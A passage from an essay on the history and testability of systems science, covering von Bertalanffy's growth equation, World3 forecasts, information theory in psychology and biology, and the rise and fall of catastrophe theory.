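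Von Bertalanffy answers the first complaint in his book, though he doesn't name Buck there. He grants that defining systems as "sets of elements standing in interaction" seems too vague to teach us much, but replies that a theorist can write the interactions as differential equations, add more conditions, and derive definite properties. That is true, and equifinality is one such property. But the content comes from the added conditions, so Buck was right about the bare concept of a system, while Hempel's point applies to everything von Bertalanffy built on it.

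To critics who said that the theory explained nothing, von Bertalanffy offered the economist Friedrich Hayek's notion of "explanation in principle". He observed that economists understand markets in general, but professors of economics are rarely millionaires. This defence is reasonable as long as the general account rules something out, which his defence of cyclical theories of history does not. He wrote that events had borne out "to a disquieting extent" the forecasts of Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee, who thought that civilisations rise and decay in a regular pattern. He then granted that nobody could have predicted the Industrial Revolution or atomic energy from the life cycles of earlier civilisations, but denied that this refuted the model, since every model captures only certain aspects of reality. A theory is not testable as stated if failed predictions don't count against it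 while successful ones count in its favour.

### Miller's overload experiments

The American psychologist James Grier Miller made the most direct attempt to test laws across levels. In *Living Systems* (1978), he set out to integrate all the sciences that deal with seven levels of life, from cells and organs up to societies and international bodies. He looked for "cross-level formal identities", hypotheses that should hold at more than one level. Because he regarded living systems as matter and energy "organized by information" (*The Nature of Living Systems*), information was a natural thing to measure at each level.

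Around 1960 he and his colleagues studied what happens when information arrives faster than a system can handle it. They worked at five levels: single nerve fibres, an animal's visual pathway, individual people, small groups and a laboratory organisation. At each level they increased the input step by step and measured the output in bits per second. The nerve fibres received electrical pulses, while the people responded to signals on a screen.

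The curves were similar. Output rose with input, levelled off, and tended to fall if the input kept rising. The nerve fibres had by far the highest ceiling, and people working together had a lower one than people working alone. Overloaded people and groups also coped in some of the same ways, by skipping messages, making more mistakes or letting a queue build up.

This was a better test than most in systems theory, because Miller ran experiments and used the same measure at every level. But there is a rival explanation for much of the result. Anything that needs time to process each signal will keep up until signals arrive too fast, and then reach a limit. A nerve fibre needs time to recover before it fires again, and a person needs time to recognise a signal and press a button. The fall in output beyond the limit is more informative, because a simple limit would leave output flat, but different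 faults could cause that fall at different levels.

The lower ceiling for groups may be largely due to how they worked. When members pass messages along a chain, the group can't go faster than its slowest member, but ten people who each handle a separate stream can process about ten times as much as one. So Miller's curves don't establish a law that links nerve cells to organisations, though overload is still worth looking for in a hospital or a control room.

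### *The Limits to Growth*

Jay Forrester developed system dynamics from control engineering, not from von Bertalanffy's work, but the method led to the best-known forecast made in the name of systems thinking. A modeller lists stocks, such as population and industrial capital, and the flows that change them, such as births and investment. The flows depend on the stocks, often after a delay, and a computer calculates the changes step by step.

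*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used a model of this kind called World3, which linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", population and industry grew into the twenty-first century and then fell sharply as resources became scarce. When the team doubled the initial resources, growth lasted longer, until pollution ended it. In other runs, early limits on population and industrial growth kept the simulated world stable.

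Researchers have since compared these runs with real-world data. In 2008 Graham Turner found that three decades of data followed the standard run more closely than the scenarios with advanced technology or deliberate stabilisation. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used a later version of the model and found that the data most closely matched two other scenarios. One doubles resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data, and the model still produced overshoot and collapse, though some of the peaks were higher and came later.

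These comparisons show that the model got the broad direction of several trends right for decades, which is more than its harshest critics expected. They can't yet show that it is right about the collapse. The logistic equation illustrates this difficulty. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate.

| Point at which unchecked growth reaches | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 |
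|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 166.8 |

In the first row, unchecked growth and both limited curves lie within about 9% of each other, and social statistics often have errors of that size. Someone with data only up to that point could fit all three curves and learn almost nothing about the ceiling. World3's scenarios also stay close together while everything grows. The best-matching scenario changed between Turner's comparison and Herrington's, which shows how little the data had settled about what would end growth, since resource limits end it in one scenario and pollution ends it in the other.

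The poor match with the stabilised world is also weak evidence for the model, because governments never adopted the policies that scenario assumes. Recalibration fits the model to existing data, so testing the recalibrated version requires new data. World3's claim about collapse therefore remains mostly untested. A sharper test would compare World3 with a simple rival, such as extending each trend separately, and see which predicts better when the trends turn.

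### What survived

Many fields now share much of the systems vocabulary. Thalos (2009), in *Systems*, describes equilibrium, attractor, gain and coupling as concepts that don't obviously belong to any one domain, and calls the mathematics behind them the "ecumenical language of engineers". The International Society for the Systems Sciences, which von Bertalanffy helped to found in 1954, now makes more modest claims for the theory. In *General System Theory by Bertalanffy*, it says the theory's lasting value is that it invites people to look for transferable principles while respecting the differences between fields.

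His most durable equation was about animals. He assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to its surface area and breaks it down in proportion to its weight *W*:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \eta W^{2/3} - \kappa W$$

Here *η* and *κ* are the rates of building up and breaking down. If a fish keeps its shape as it grows, its weight varies as the cube of its length *L*, and the equation simplifies to

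$$\frac{dL}{dt} = k(L_\infty - L)$$

where *L*∞ is the length at which growth stops. This has the same form as the equation for the chemical tank. A fish with a maximum length of 100 cm and a *k* of 0.2 per year, starting from a negligible size, is about 18 cm long after one year, 63 cm after five and 86 cm after ten.

Fisheries scientists need such figures to decide when to catch fish. Fish caught too young are small, but if the boats wait too long, many will have died of other causes. Suppose the fish above have a natural death rate of 0.2 per year, so about 18% die each year. The total weight of a group born in the same year then peaks just before the age of seven, when the survivors are 75 cm long. In 1957 Ray Beverton and Sidney Holt built a model that combined von Bertalanffy's growth equation with the arrival of young fish, natural deaths and catches. By 1968, von Bertalanffy reports,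 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the British fisheries ministry were using the model routinely. Fisheries scientists still fit his curve to fish of known age.

Fisheries scientists use von Bertalanffy's growth equation as a tool, estimating *L*∞ and *k* separately for each stock. The physiology behind it isn't universal even among animals. Von Bertalanffy himself noted that in insect larvae and some snails, metabolism rises in proportion to weight, not surface area. If tissue-building also rises in proportion to weight, his equation gives exponential growth with no maximum size.

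## What happened when information theory was applied outside engineering?

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built information theory to work out how much information a noisy telephone or telegraph line can carry. This was a narrower aim than that of cybernetics or general systems theory. Within eight years, psychologists, biologists, linguists and economists were also measuring information in bits. Most of their findings from those years did not last. The better results came from researchers who measured how often each signal occurs and specified what limits the system, and from people who kept a useful formula but dropped the theory behind it.

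### What Shannon measured

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. The engineer needs to know which messages the sender might choose and how probable each is. Their meaning is irrelevant, so a telegram announcing a death can take as many bits as one ordering coal.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about the message before it arrives. Noise leaves some uncertainty afterwards, so

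$$\text{information transmitted} = \text{uncertainty before} - \text{uncertainty after}$$

Suppose a line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers and flips one digit in ten at random. Before a digit arrives, the receiver's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the receiver is 90% sure which digit was sent, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so each digit transmits about 0.53 bits. The most a line can transmit, over all ways of using it, is its *channel capacity*.

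Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but it also cuts the speed to a third, and more repetition slows the line further. Shannon proved the surprising result that better codes exist, which can make errors as rare as anyone likes while the line still carries nearly 0.53 bits per digit. These codes work on very long blocks of digits, so the sender has to store a lot of the message before transmitting any of it. That requirement is a minor problem for a telephone company, but it caused trouble in psychology.

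### The bandwagon

The formulas need only a list of possibilities and their probabilities, so a psychologist could apply them to lights, tones or words and compare the results in one unit. Many psychologists had also worked with communication engineers during the war. One of them, George Miller (not the James Grier Miller of *Living Systems*), wrote that psychologists who worked with engineers dropped words like "noise" and "channel capacity" "into surprising contexts."

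In 1961, John Pierce, who worked with Shannon at Bell Labs, wrote that much of the work applying information theory outside engineering attached new terms to old and vague ideas in the hope of clarifying them by "a sort of sympathetic magic" (reprinted in Mind Hacks, *Information theory and psychology*, 2016). He also criticized engineers. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), he judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work.

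In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon (1956) responded in *The Bandwagon*. He thought publicity had inflated the theory "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments." Its core was a branch of mathematics, and its main results might not matter to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in those fields and called some results promising, but he wrote that applying them required "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification," not just translating words into a new field. For example, he thought experiments, rather than mathematics, had to establish whether people sometimes act like an ideal decoder.

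### Reaction times and the magical number seven

Psychologists had begun with experiments. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick, mostly using himself as the subject, measured how quickly a person could press the matching key when one of up to ten lamps lit. Reaction time rose roughly in proportion to log₂(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of lamps in use and the extra 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp lights. His fits to his own times, and to those Julius Merkel had published in 1885, imply that subjects transmitted between five and seven bits of information a second. When Hick hurried and made mistakes, the information he transmitted still fitted the curve.

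Ray Hyman ran a sharper test in 1953. Four people learned to respond to each of up to eight lights by saying its short name. Hyman varied the uncertainty by using more lights, by lighting some more often than others, and by making each light partly predictable from the last. Whichever way he varied it, average reaction time rose in a nearly straight line with the number of bits, from about 0.2 seconds at zero bits and by very roughly 0.15 seconds per bit, with differences between people. If people had merely searched through a list of options, only the number of lights would have mattered.

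Reaction time depended less on the number of alternatives when others changed the task. In 1959 J. A. Leonard made the key vibrate under the finger that had to press it, and reaction time hardly rose between two and eight alternatives. Long practice also made the increase smaller. The increase therefore depended on how hard it was to match a signal to its response, which a fixed capacity in bits would not explain.

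George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) collected studies of a different limit. In one, listeners had to identify single tones by pitch. They made almost no mistakes with two or three tones, but with more tones the information they transmitted levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, and about 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

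Miller then showed that the limit on memory is a roughly constant number of familiar units, which he called chunks, rather than a fixed number of bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which is 7 × 3.3, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they should also manage 23 binary digits, but they manage about nine. They can repeat about five short words, which is around 50 bits if each comes from a list of a thousand. Information theory was useful here because measuring in bits ruled out a limit in bits. Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence."

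### Why the programme in psychology faded

In 2003 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had attended the information theory seminar at MIT in the early 1950s, asked what had become of the theory in psychology. By then little of it remained there except the word "bit". His main explanation was that Shannon's theory treats messages as interchangeable labels, while the things people see and hear resemble each other to different degrees.

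*Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (Laming, 2010) includes data that show what Luce meant. Listeners judged tones at ten levels of loudness, from 68 to 86 decibels. They heard the 76-decibel tone 215 times, named it correctly 108 times and chose one of the two neighbouring levels 88 times. Nobody placed it at either end of the scale. If the ten response labels were scrambled so that listeners reliably confused the quietest tones with the loudest, the information transmitted would be exactly the same, although the pattern of errors would be very different. Luce added that people's judgement of a tone depends on the tone before it, more strongly when the two are close together.

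Laming objected that the derivation of Hick's result assumes people work at or near channel capacity, which in Shannon's theory requires coding long blocks of signals. But a person in Hick's experiment answers one lamp at a time, and people are bad at storing a sequence while responding to it. Laming reports results in which sailors responded correctly to the current signal every time, but only 86% of the time to the signal two steps back and 55% of the time to the one three steps back.

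These objections seem to rule out the idea that the mind is a channel with one fixed capacity, but they don't rule out models that include the resemblances between stimuli. Noga Zaslavsky returned to Luce's argument in a 2024 UC Irvine talk, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* In 2018 she and her colleagues had found that the colour words of more than a hundred languages come close to the best possible trade-off between a simple vocabulary and an accurate one. In their model, confusing red with orange is a smaller error than confusing red with green.

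### Fitts's law

Paul Fitts was an aviation psychologist who, as the design site UX Tigers recounts, had spent the war showing that "pilot error" was often the designer's error, such as identical levers side by side for the flaps and the landing gear. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, extended Shannon's concepts to movement. His subjects tapped a stylus back and forth between two metal plates as fast as they could, moved discs from one peg to another, and put pins into holes. By analogy with signal and noise, he gave each movement an index of difficulty in bits:

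$$ID = \log_2\left(\frac{2A}{W}\right)$$

Here *A* is the distance to the centre of the target and *W* is its width. For a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away, 2*A*/*W* is 16, so the index is 4 bits. Either halving the distance to 8 cm or doubling the width to 4 cm lowers the index to 3 bits.

Four of his results for tapping with a light stylus show how well this worked:

| Width (inches) | Distance (inches) | Index (bits) | Time (seconds) | Bits per second |
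|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.39 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.39 | 10.2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 7 | 0.73 | 9.6 |

In the middle rows, one movement is eight times as long as the other, but its target is also eight times as wide, and the two take the same time. A constant capacity fits the first row badly. In practice, researchers fit a straight line, time = *a* + *b* × *ID*, and estimate *a* and *b* for each device and group of people.

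The engineers E. R. F. W. Crossman and P. J. Goodeve pointed out in 1963 that this formula can be derived from a feedback loop, without channel capacity. Suppose that each correction halves the distance to the centre of the target, as it did for the hand in the numerical example of cybernetics when *k* was 0.5. From 16 cm away, four corrections bring the hand to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 cm from the centre, which is the edge of a target 2 cm wide. From 8 cm, it takes three. The number of corrections equals Fitts's index, so if each takes the same time, his law follows. Real movements are less regular, with one large movement and often only one or two corrections, and later models allow for that.

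Even the number of bits is partly a convention. Many researchers now use log₂(*A*/*W* + 1), which is closer to Shannon's formula for a noisy channel and gives the 16 cm movement 3.2 bits instead of 4. Designers can accept this because they want to predict movement times. In 1978 Stuart Card and colleagues at Xerox compared a mouse with a joystick and two sets of keys for selecting text. The mouse was fastest, and each extra bit added about as much time as Fitts had found for the bare hand, which suggested that a better pointing device could not be much faster. Fitts's law held as an empirical regularity about aimed movements and did not depend on the theory that had suggested it.

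### Counting bits in living things

Henry Quastler, a doctor who became an expert on radiation after the atomic bombings, led the early effort in biology with the physicist Sidney Dancoff. A 1952 conference at the University of Illinois led to a book of essays, which Information Philosopher credits with the first estimates of the information in a crystal, a protein and a bacterial cell. Hopes for the approach were high. Reviewing *Essays on the Use of Information Theory in Biology*, Hoffman put information last in a series of names for what makes cells alive, which ran "from spirit to negative entropy."

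Dancoff and Quastler estimated that specifying a human body atom by atom would take on the order of 10²⁸ bits, and that specifying it molecule by molecule would take several hundred times fewer. Neither estimate is wrong, but a biologist could do little with either. Both depended on which arrangements they counted as possible, and nobody had measured how often cells were in each arrangement or shown that anything in the cell responded to the differences between them.

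Coding ideas did produce one bold prediction about genes. DNA has four kinds of base, and proteins have twenty kinds of amino acid. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, so the code needs at least three bases per amino acid, which gives 64. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel asked why only twenty amino acids occur. They supposed that a cell must be able to read a string of triplets without marks between them. This rules out AAA, because in AAAAAA the cell could not tell where a triplet starts. The code can also use only one of ABC, BCA and CAB, because ABCABC contains all three. Removing the four triplets like AAA leaves 60, and using one in three of those gives exactly twenty.

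An experiment in 1961 showed that this beautiful argument was wrong. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA made of a single repeated base to cell extracts. RNA is the molecule that carries a gene's sequence to the cell's protein-making machinery. The extracts made a protein from it, although the scheme assigned no amino acid to a triplet of identical bases. Biochemists worked out the actual code by experiment, and it uses 61 triplets for the twenty amino acids.

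Shannon's measure requires only probabilities that link one variable to another, and biologists can measure those. Maynard Smith (2000) quotes a more general objection that therefore goes too far, which is that the concepts do not apply to DNA because a chemical system has no coder, transmitter, receiver or decoder.

In 1986, Thomas Schneider and colleagues measured the information in the sites on RNA where bacteria begin to make proteins. A position in a site carries 2 bits if it always has the same base and none if all four bases are equally common there. Adding up the positions gave about 11 bits per site. They then calculated that a cell would need log₂(4,000,000/2,600), or 10.6 bits, to pick out roughly 2,600 sites among 4 million positions. The two numbers come from different data and nearly agree. Molecular biologists now routinely draw these measurements as "sequence logos", in which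 taller letters mark the positions that carry more information.

### The fly's eye

In the early 1960s the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory nerves encode what an animal usually encounters as efficiently as they can, an idea known as efficient coding. Simon Laughlin tested it in 1981 on cells in the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast. Such a cell's voltage can vary only within a fixed range, and noise blurs small differences. If the noise is equal across the range, the cell transmits the most information when it uses every part of the range equally often.

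Suppose a cell has four distinguishable responses. If it gives each one an equal slice of the contrast scale, and the middle two slices each contain 45% of the contrasts the fly sees and the outer two 5% each, the responses have an entropy of 1.47 bits. If it divides the scale so that each response covers 25% of the contrasts the fly sees, the entropy is 2 bits. With many responses, the best response curve rises steeply where contrasts are common and flattens where they are rare. This curve is the cumulative distribution of the contrasts, so the response to each contrast is proportional to the share of contrasts below it.

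Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, such as woodland, and calculated the response curve from them. He then recorded from the cells, and their responses followed it closely. The steepness of the curve is the evidence, because he took it from the scenes and did not adjust it to fit the cells. The S shape alone proves little, since any neuron with a limited range will tend to have one. In 2000 Naama Brenner, William Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck changed the distribution of stimuli. When they showed a fly a wider range of movements, the response curve of a motion-sensitive neuron stretched to match.

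Laughlin's prediction required a measured distribution of signals and a stated limit on what the cell could do with them. Quastler's contributors had neither. Efficient coding has held mainly in the early stages of the senses, where experimenters can measure the signals and specify the limit.

### Stripes in a fly embryo

Shannon's remark about ideal decoders got an unusually direct test in the fruit fly embryo. A few hours after the egg is laid, cells along its length start to express "pair-rule" genes in narrow stripes, which outline the segments of the later body. The cells are responding to the levels of four "gap" genes, which vary from head to tail and in turn respond to signals from the mother. The gap genes might be noisy, with later steps correcting their errors, or their levels might already specify each cell's position precisely.

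Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network*, a preprint of work that appeared in *Cell* in 2019, measured all four levels in 38 normal embryos, including how much they vary at each position. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position for a cell with given levels:

$$P(\text{position}\mid\text{levels}) = \frac{P(\text{levels}\mid\text{position})\,P(\text{position})}{P(\text{levels})}$$

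The level of one gene often isn't enough to locate a cell, because the same level can occur on both sides of a peak. The levels of all four genes together locate a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length. This shows that the gene levels contain information about position, but not that the embryo uses it.

So Petkova and colleagues measured gap gene levels in six kinds of mutant embryo that lacked one or two of the maternal signals, and translated the levels into positions with the dictionary from normal embryos. In a mutant without the maternal gene *bicoid*, cells 55% of the way along have the levels normally found at 67%, where a stripe forms. The prediction is therefore a stripe at 55%, and one appears there. Cells 23% of the way along have the levels normally found at 75%, the position of the seventh and last stripe, and these mutants do grow a copy of that stripe near the head.

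Across the six mutants, the decoder correctly predicted 57 sharp stripes, almost all of them within the normal variation between embryos. It missed three stripes and predicted two that never appeared. Biologists already knew about some of the mutants' oddities, including the duplicated last stripe, but the researchers built the dictionary from normal embryos alone and had no parameters to adjust afterwards. This is a strong result by the standards for a fair test. The view that the gap genes are too noisy to guide cells precisely gives no reason to expect it.

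The reason to expect an embryo to decode well came from outside information theory. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* traces that assumption to natural selection, which may favour systems that do their jobs as well as possible. The best possible performance also depends on which signals a cell can read. Petkova and colleagues assumed that each cell reads only its own four levels. *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification* reports that a decoder locates a cell more accurately when it also reads the neighbouring cells, so reading only its own levels is optimal for a cell only if it cannot read its neighbours'.

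## Why did catastrophe theory rise and collapse in the 1970s?

Unlike Shannon, who tried to slow the spread of his theory into other fields, the promoters of catastrophe theory were keen to spread theirs. Catastrophe theory began as a theorem that René Thom worked out in the 1960s in topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, applied it to dogs, prisons, wars, stock markets and eating disorders. By 1978 other mathematicians had attacked those applications so effectively that most fields gradually dropped the theory.

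The theorem was correct, but Zeeman and others seldom showed that its conditions held for the things they modelled, and they could adjust their models to fit almost any sudden change. Developmental biologists have since had more success with similar geometry, because they used it to predict the results of experiments on cells.

In *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, Zeeman argued that calculus describes smooth change well but not sudden change, such as a dog attacking or a market crashing. He thought Thom's work could give the "inexact" sciences, especially biology and the social sciences, the mathematical language they lacked. The economist J. Barkley Rosser, in *The rise and fall of catastrophe theory applications in economics*, suspects that radical politics and the oil shock also helped by making a theory of sudden upheaval attractive.

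### What Thom's theorem classifies

The theorem covers systems that settle the way a marble in a tray of syrup rolls to the bottom of the nearest hollow and stops. The *potential* is the height of the tray at each point. If someone slowly bends the tray, the marble's hollow may flatten out and disappear, and the marble then rolls into another one. A smooth change in the *control variables*, the quantities that bend the tray, can therefore change the marble's position abruptly.

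Thom asked how many basically different ways this can happen. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* gives his answer as only seven types of jump, the *elementary catastrophes*, under three conditions. The system must settle at a local minimum of a potential, so quickly that its path there doesn't matter. No more than four control variables may change. The type of jump must also be structurally stable, which means that slightly altering the potential can't turn it into a different type.

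A large part of the appeal was that the number of variables inside the system makes no difference. A brain has billions of neurons, but if two control variables govern some aspect of it and the conditions hold, one well-chosen variable is enough to describe its jumps. The most complicated possibility is a cusp, which has a simple equation. So a psychologist could apparently draw the right kind of graph without knowing how the brain works.

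This convenience limits what the theorem can predict. Because the theorem treats two graphs as the same if smooth stretching and bending turns one into the other, it can show what kind of jump to expect, but not how angry a dog has to be before it bites.

Zeeman's machine, built from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands, meets the theory's conditions. The energy stored in the bands is the potential, and friction makes the disc settle. Moving the free end of one band usually turns the disc smoothly, but at some points the disc suddenly swings round, and those points trace a diamond with a cusp at each corner. A compressed beam that snaps from one curve to the other under a load works similarly. In both cases, the potential comes from known physics.

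Nobody knew the potential for dogs or governments, or whether there was one. Zeeman still wrote that whenever a smoothly changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe." That claim leaves out the theorem's main condition, that a potential exists. In the same article, he said that brains also have attractors that are cycles, such as the alpha rhythm, and that mathematicians didn't yet know the rules for jumps between them.

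### The cusp in numbers

The cusp has one state variable, *x*, and two control variables, *a* and *b*. Its potential is

$$V = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{a x^2}{2} - bx$$

The system rests where the potential is flat, so its equilibria solve

$$x^3 - ax - b = 0$$

A jump happens when a hollow merges with the ridge beside it. At that point the slope's own rate of change is also zero, so 3*x*² = *a*. Putting this into the equation for the equilibria gives *b* = −2*x*³, and eliminating *x* from the two results gives

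$$4a^3 = 27b^2$$

When *a* is 3, the jumps come at *b* = 2 and *b* = −2. The table shows where the system rests as *b* slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then slowly falls again.

| *b* | *x* while *b* rises | *x* while *b* falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

As *b* rises, *x* increases gradually from −2.10 to −1. When *b* reaches 2, the lower hollow disappears and *x* jumps from −1 to 2. Bringing *b* back just below 2 doesn't undo the jump, because the upper hollow still exists. The system stays there until *b* falls to −2, when *x* drops from 1 to −2. When *b* is between −2 and 2, *x* depends on where the system has been as well as on *b*. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

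The other control variable, *a*, determines whether the system jumps and how wide the range with two possible states is. When *a* is 1, the jumps come at *b* = 0.38 and −0.38, so the range is much narrower. When *a* is zero or negative, there are no jumps. If *b* stays at 0 while *a* rises from below zero to 3, the system must move from the middle to either 1.73 or −1.73, and a tiny push can decide which.

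A modeller needs more than the potential to predict when a system will jump. The standard equation for liquids and gases has a cusp, yet water normally boils and steam condenses at the same temperature, without hysteresis. Zeeman handled this with a different rule, under which a system moves to a deeper hollow as soon as one exists. In the example above, both jumps would then come at *b* = 0. A modeller has to find out from the system itself which rule applies. The choice matters because hysteresis, which this rule excludes, is one of the main predictions of Zeeman's models of behaviour.

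### An angry dog and a troubled prison

Zeeman based his best-known model on a remark by the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz that rage and fear both drive aggression in dogs. An observer can judge a dog's rage from how far it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and its fear from how far it flattens its ears. Rage and fear were the model's two control variables, and the state variable was the dog's behaviour, on a scale from flight through indifference to attack.

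A dog that is both furious and terrified usually either attacks or runs, so Zeeman drew a surface with two stable levels where both emotions are strong. In the equation, *a* is roughly the strength of the two emotions together and *b* is how far rage exceeds fear. The model implies that an attacking dog that grows more afraid will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee, and that a cowering dog that grows angrier will suddenly attack.

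The two stable levels are not evidence for Zeeman's model, because he built them in. The cusp adds other features to look for, including hysteresis, and he sensibly advised experimenters to look for all of them whenever one turned up. He also admitted that the model described the dog's behaviour without explaining it.

Zeeman got a more precise prediction from fish that defend nests on coral reefs. A fish that meets a larger rival far from its nest flees towards the nest, then turns to fight at some distance from it. A fish that starts at its nest chases the intruder outwards, then gives up at some distance. He predicted that the fish gives up farther from the nest than it turns to fight. This is a good prediction because measuring the two distances would test it, but a fish that is slow to react would produce the same gap. Watching slower chases could separate the two explanations, since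 the gap should shrink if slow reactions cause it but remain in the cusp model.

*A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman and several colleagues, 1975) proposed that disorder in a prison depends on the inmates' tension and alienation. The paper applied this model to 1972 records from Gartree, a high-security prison in England. It measured alienation by punishments plus segregation, and tension by the total of sickness reports, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. It interpreted the plotted points as lying on two levels of a cusp surface, one quiet and one disturbed.

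These measures are hard to defend. An outbreak of flu would raise the "tension" in the prison even if nobody was any angrier. Someone who draws the fold lines after seeing which weeks were violent can usually put most weeks on the right side. A fair test would have kept the 1972 surface fixed and checked whether it predicted later trouble. Wheatley, an assistant prison governor writing in 1981, lists riots at Gartree in 1974 and 1978 that could have been used for this test. Rosser defends catastrophe theory in general but accepts most of the criticism of this model.

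### The attack of 1977 and 1978

The mathematician Héctor Sussmann began the criticism in 1976. In *Catastrophe Theory*, he described his view of science as "Popperian", meaning that he expected a theory to make claims that could be proved wrong. The following year he and Raphael Zahler published the argument in *Nature*. Gina Kolata, a reporter at *Science*, brought it to a wider audience with an article titled "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes".

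*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) uses as its detailed example the war model that Zeeman developed with C. A. Isnard. The model's control variables are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and its state variable runs from surrender to all-out attack. The government follows public opinion, which splits into hawks and doves when threat and cost are both high. A nation may therefore make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war. Isnard and Zeeman called their examples "modest" and hoped they would encourage specialists to try the method. Sussmann and Zahler replied that the catastrophes merely restated the fact that sudden changes happen.

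Zeeman's own extension of the model supports his critics. In the cusp model, compromise is not a stable position when threat and cost are both high. But if many citizens do favour negotiating, he could switch to the butterfly, another elementary catastrophe with two more control variables and a third stable level. The theory can therefore fit either a divided public or one with a large middle group, so the claim that catastrophes govern the outbreak of war is not testable as stated. Particular models can be tested once somebody specifies how to measure threat and cost and where the folds lie.

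Zeeman used the butterfly again to model anorexia, with reassurance as the factor that makes a return to normal eating possible. He reported that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only those treated by his collaborator, a therapist who used trances, said they were completely cured. Without a proper comparison group, the survey is weak evidence even for the therapy, and it is no evidence that the patients' brains contained a butterfly catastrophe. By the end of the decade, the cusp had reached philosophy, in Zwick's *The Cusp Catastrophe and the Laws of Dialectics* (1979).

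Critics also pointed out that the mathematics often didn't apply. Most economies and institutions have no known potential. Some modellers used time as a control variable, which the theorem doesn't allow, because a control variable must in principle be able to stay fixed while the system settles. The seven catastrophes also cover only a small fraction of the ways a system can change suddenly.

Stephen Smale reviewed Zeeman's selected papers for the American Mathematical Society and thought that a good model has to start from close study of the phenomenon, with the mathematics coming afterwards (Smale, 1978). His opinion carried weight because he had helped create the modern theory of dynamical systems. He had also been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman and had encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study catastrophe theory, so he was not predisposed against the subject.

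### Did the rejection go too far?

Rosser argues that the backlash against catastrophe theory went too far, at least in economics. His best example is Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock market, which has two kinds of traders. Some buy shares that are cheap relative to their true value, and others chase trends. The more trend-chasers there are, the more easily the market crashes. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the trend-chasers don't have rational expectations. That objection now looks weak, since American shares fell 22% in a single day in October 1987 and economists now routinely build models with traders who follow trends.

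Rosser is right about this criticism, but the part of the model that lasted was the idea about traders, which came from thinking about markets. He acknowledges that few of the later models use catastrophe theory. He makes a stronger case with applications that meet the theorem's conditions, such as some models of regional trade, and with practical ones, such as a 1986 model of how to fish for trout in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse.

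He also disputes Sussmann and Zahler's argument that nobody can verify such a surface because some curved surface will pass near any set of points. Taken literally, that argument would rule out every nonlinear model in statistics. Statisticians had methods for fitting a cusp by the late 1970s, and in 1986 two economists applied one to American inflation and unemployment from 1957 to 1983. They put the tip of the cusp at about 7% unemployment and 7% expected inflation, and described the inflation of 1973–74 as a jump to the upper level. The method was respectable, but the steep rise in oil prices at the time explains much of that inflation without any fold in the surface.

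Thom gave up much of the claim that catastrophe theory was useful in practice. In 1977 he worried that it might "have the same fate as cybernetics", and in 1983 he wrote that the main criticism, that its models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He still valued the theory as a way to understand and classify similar situations. This defended it as a body of theorems and a source of ideas, which few of its critics had objected to. The theory did not fulfil Zeeman's larger hope that it would do for the social sciences what calculus did for physics.

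### Landscapes for cells

Thom had been interested in embryos from the start, and he called his 1972 book *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*. He built on an image by the British biologist Conrad Waddington, who compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Each valley leads to a different kind of cell, such as muscle or nerve.

The equations for a network of genes do not usually come from a potential, which seems to rule out the landscape image. In the 1960s Smale, later one of catastrophe theory's sharpest critics, showed how to get around this, and his work provides much of the justification for the theory's return in biology. If a system is structurally stable, has a limited number of resting states, and never cycles or behaves chaotically, one can define a height that always falls as the system moves. The system may cross the slope at an angle,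 so the height doesn't determine its direction, and the modeller has to supply that information separately.

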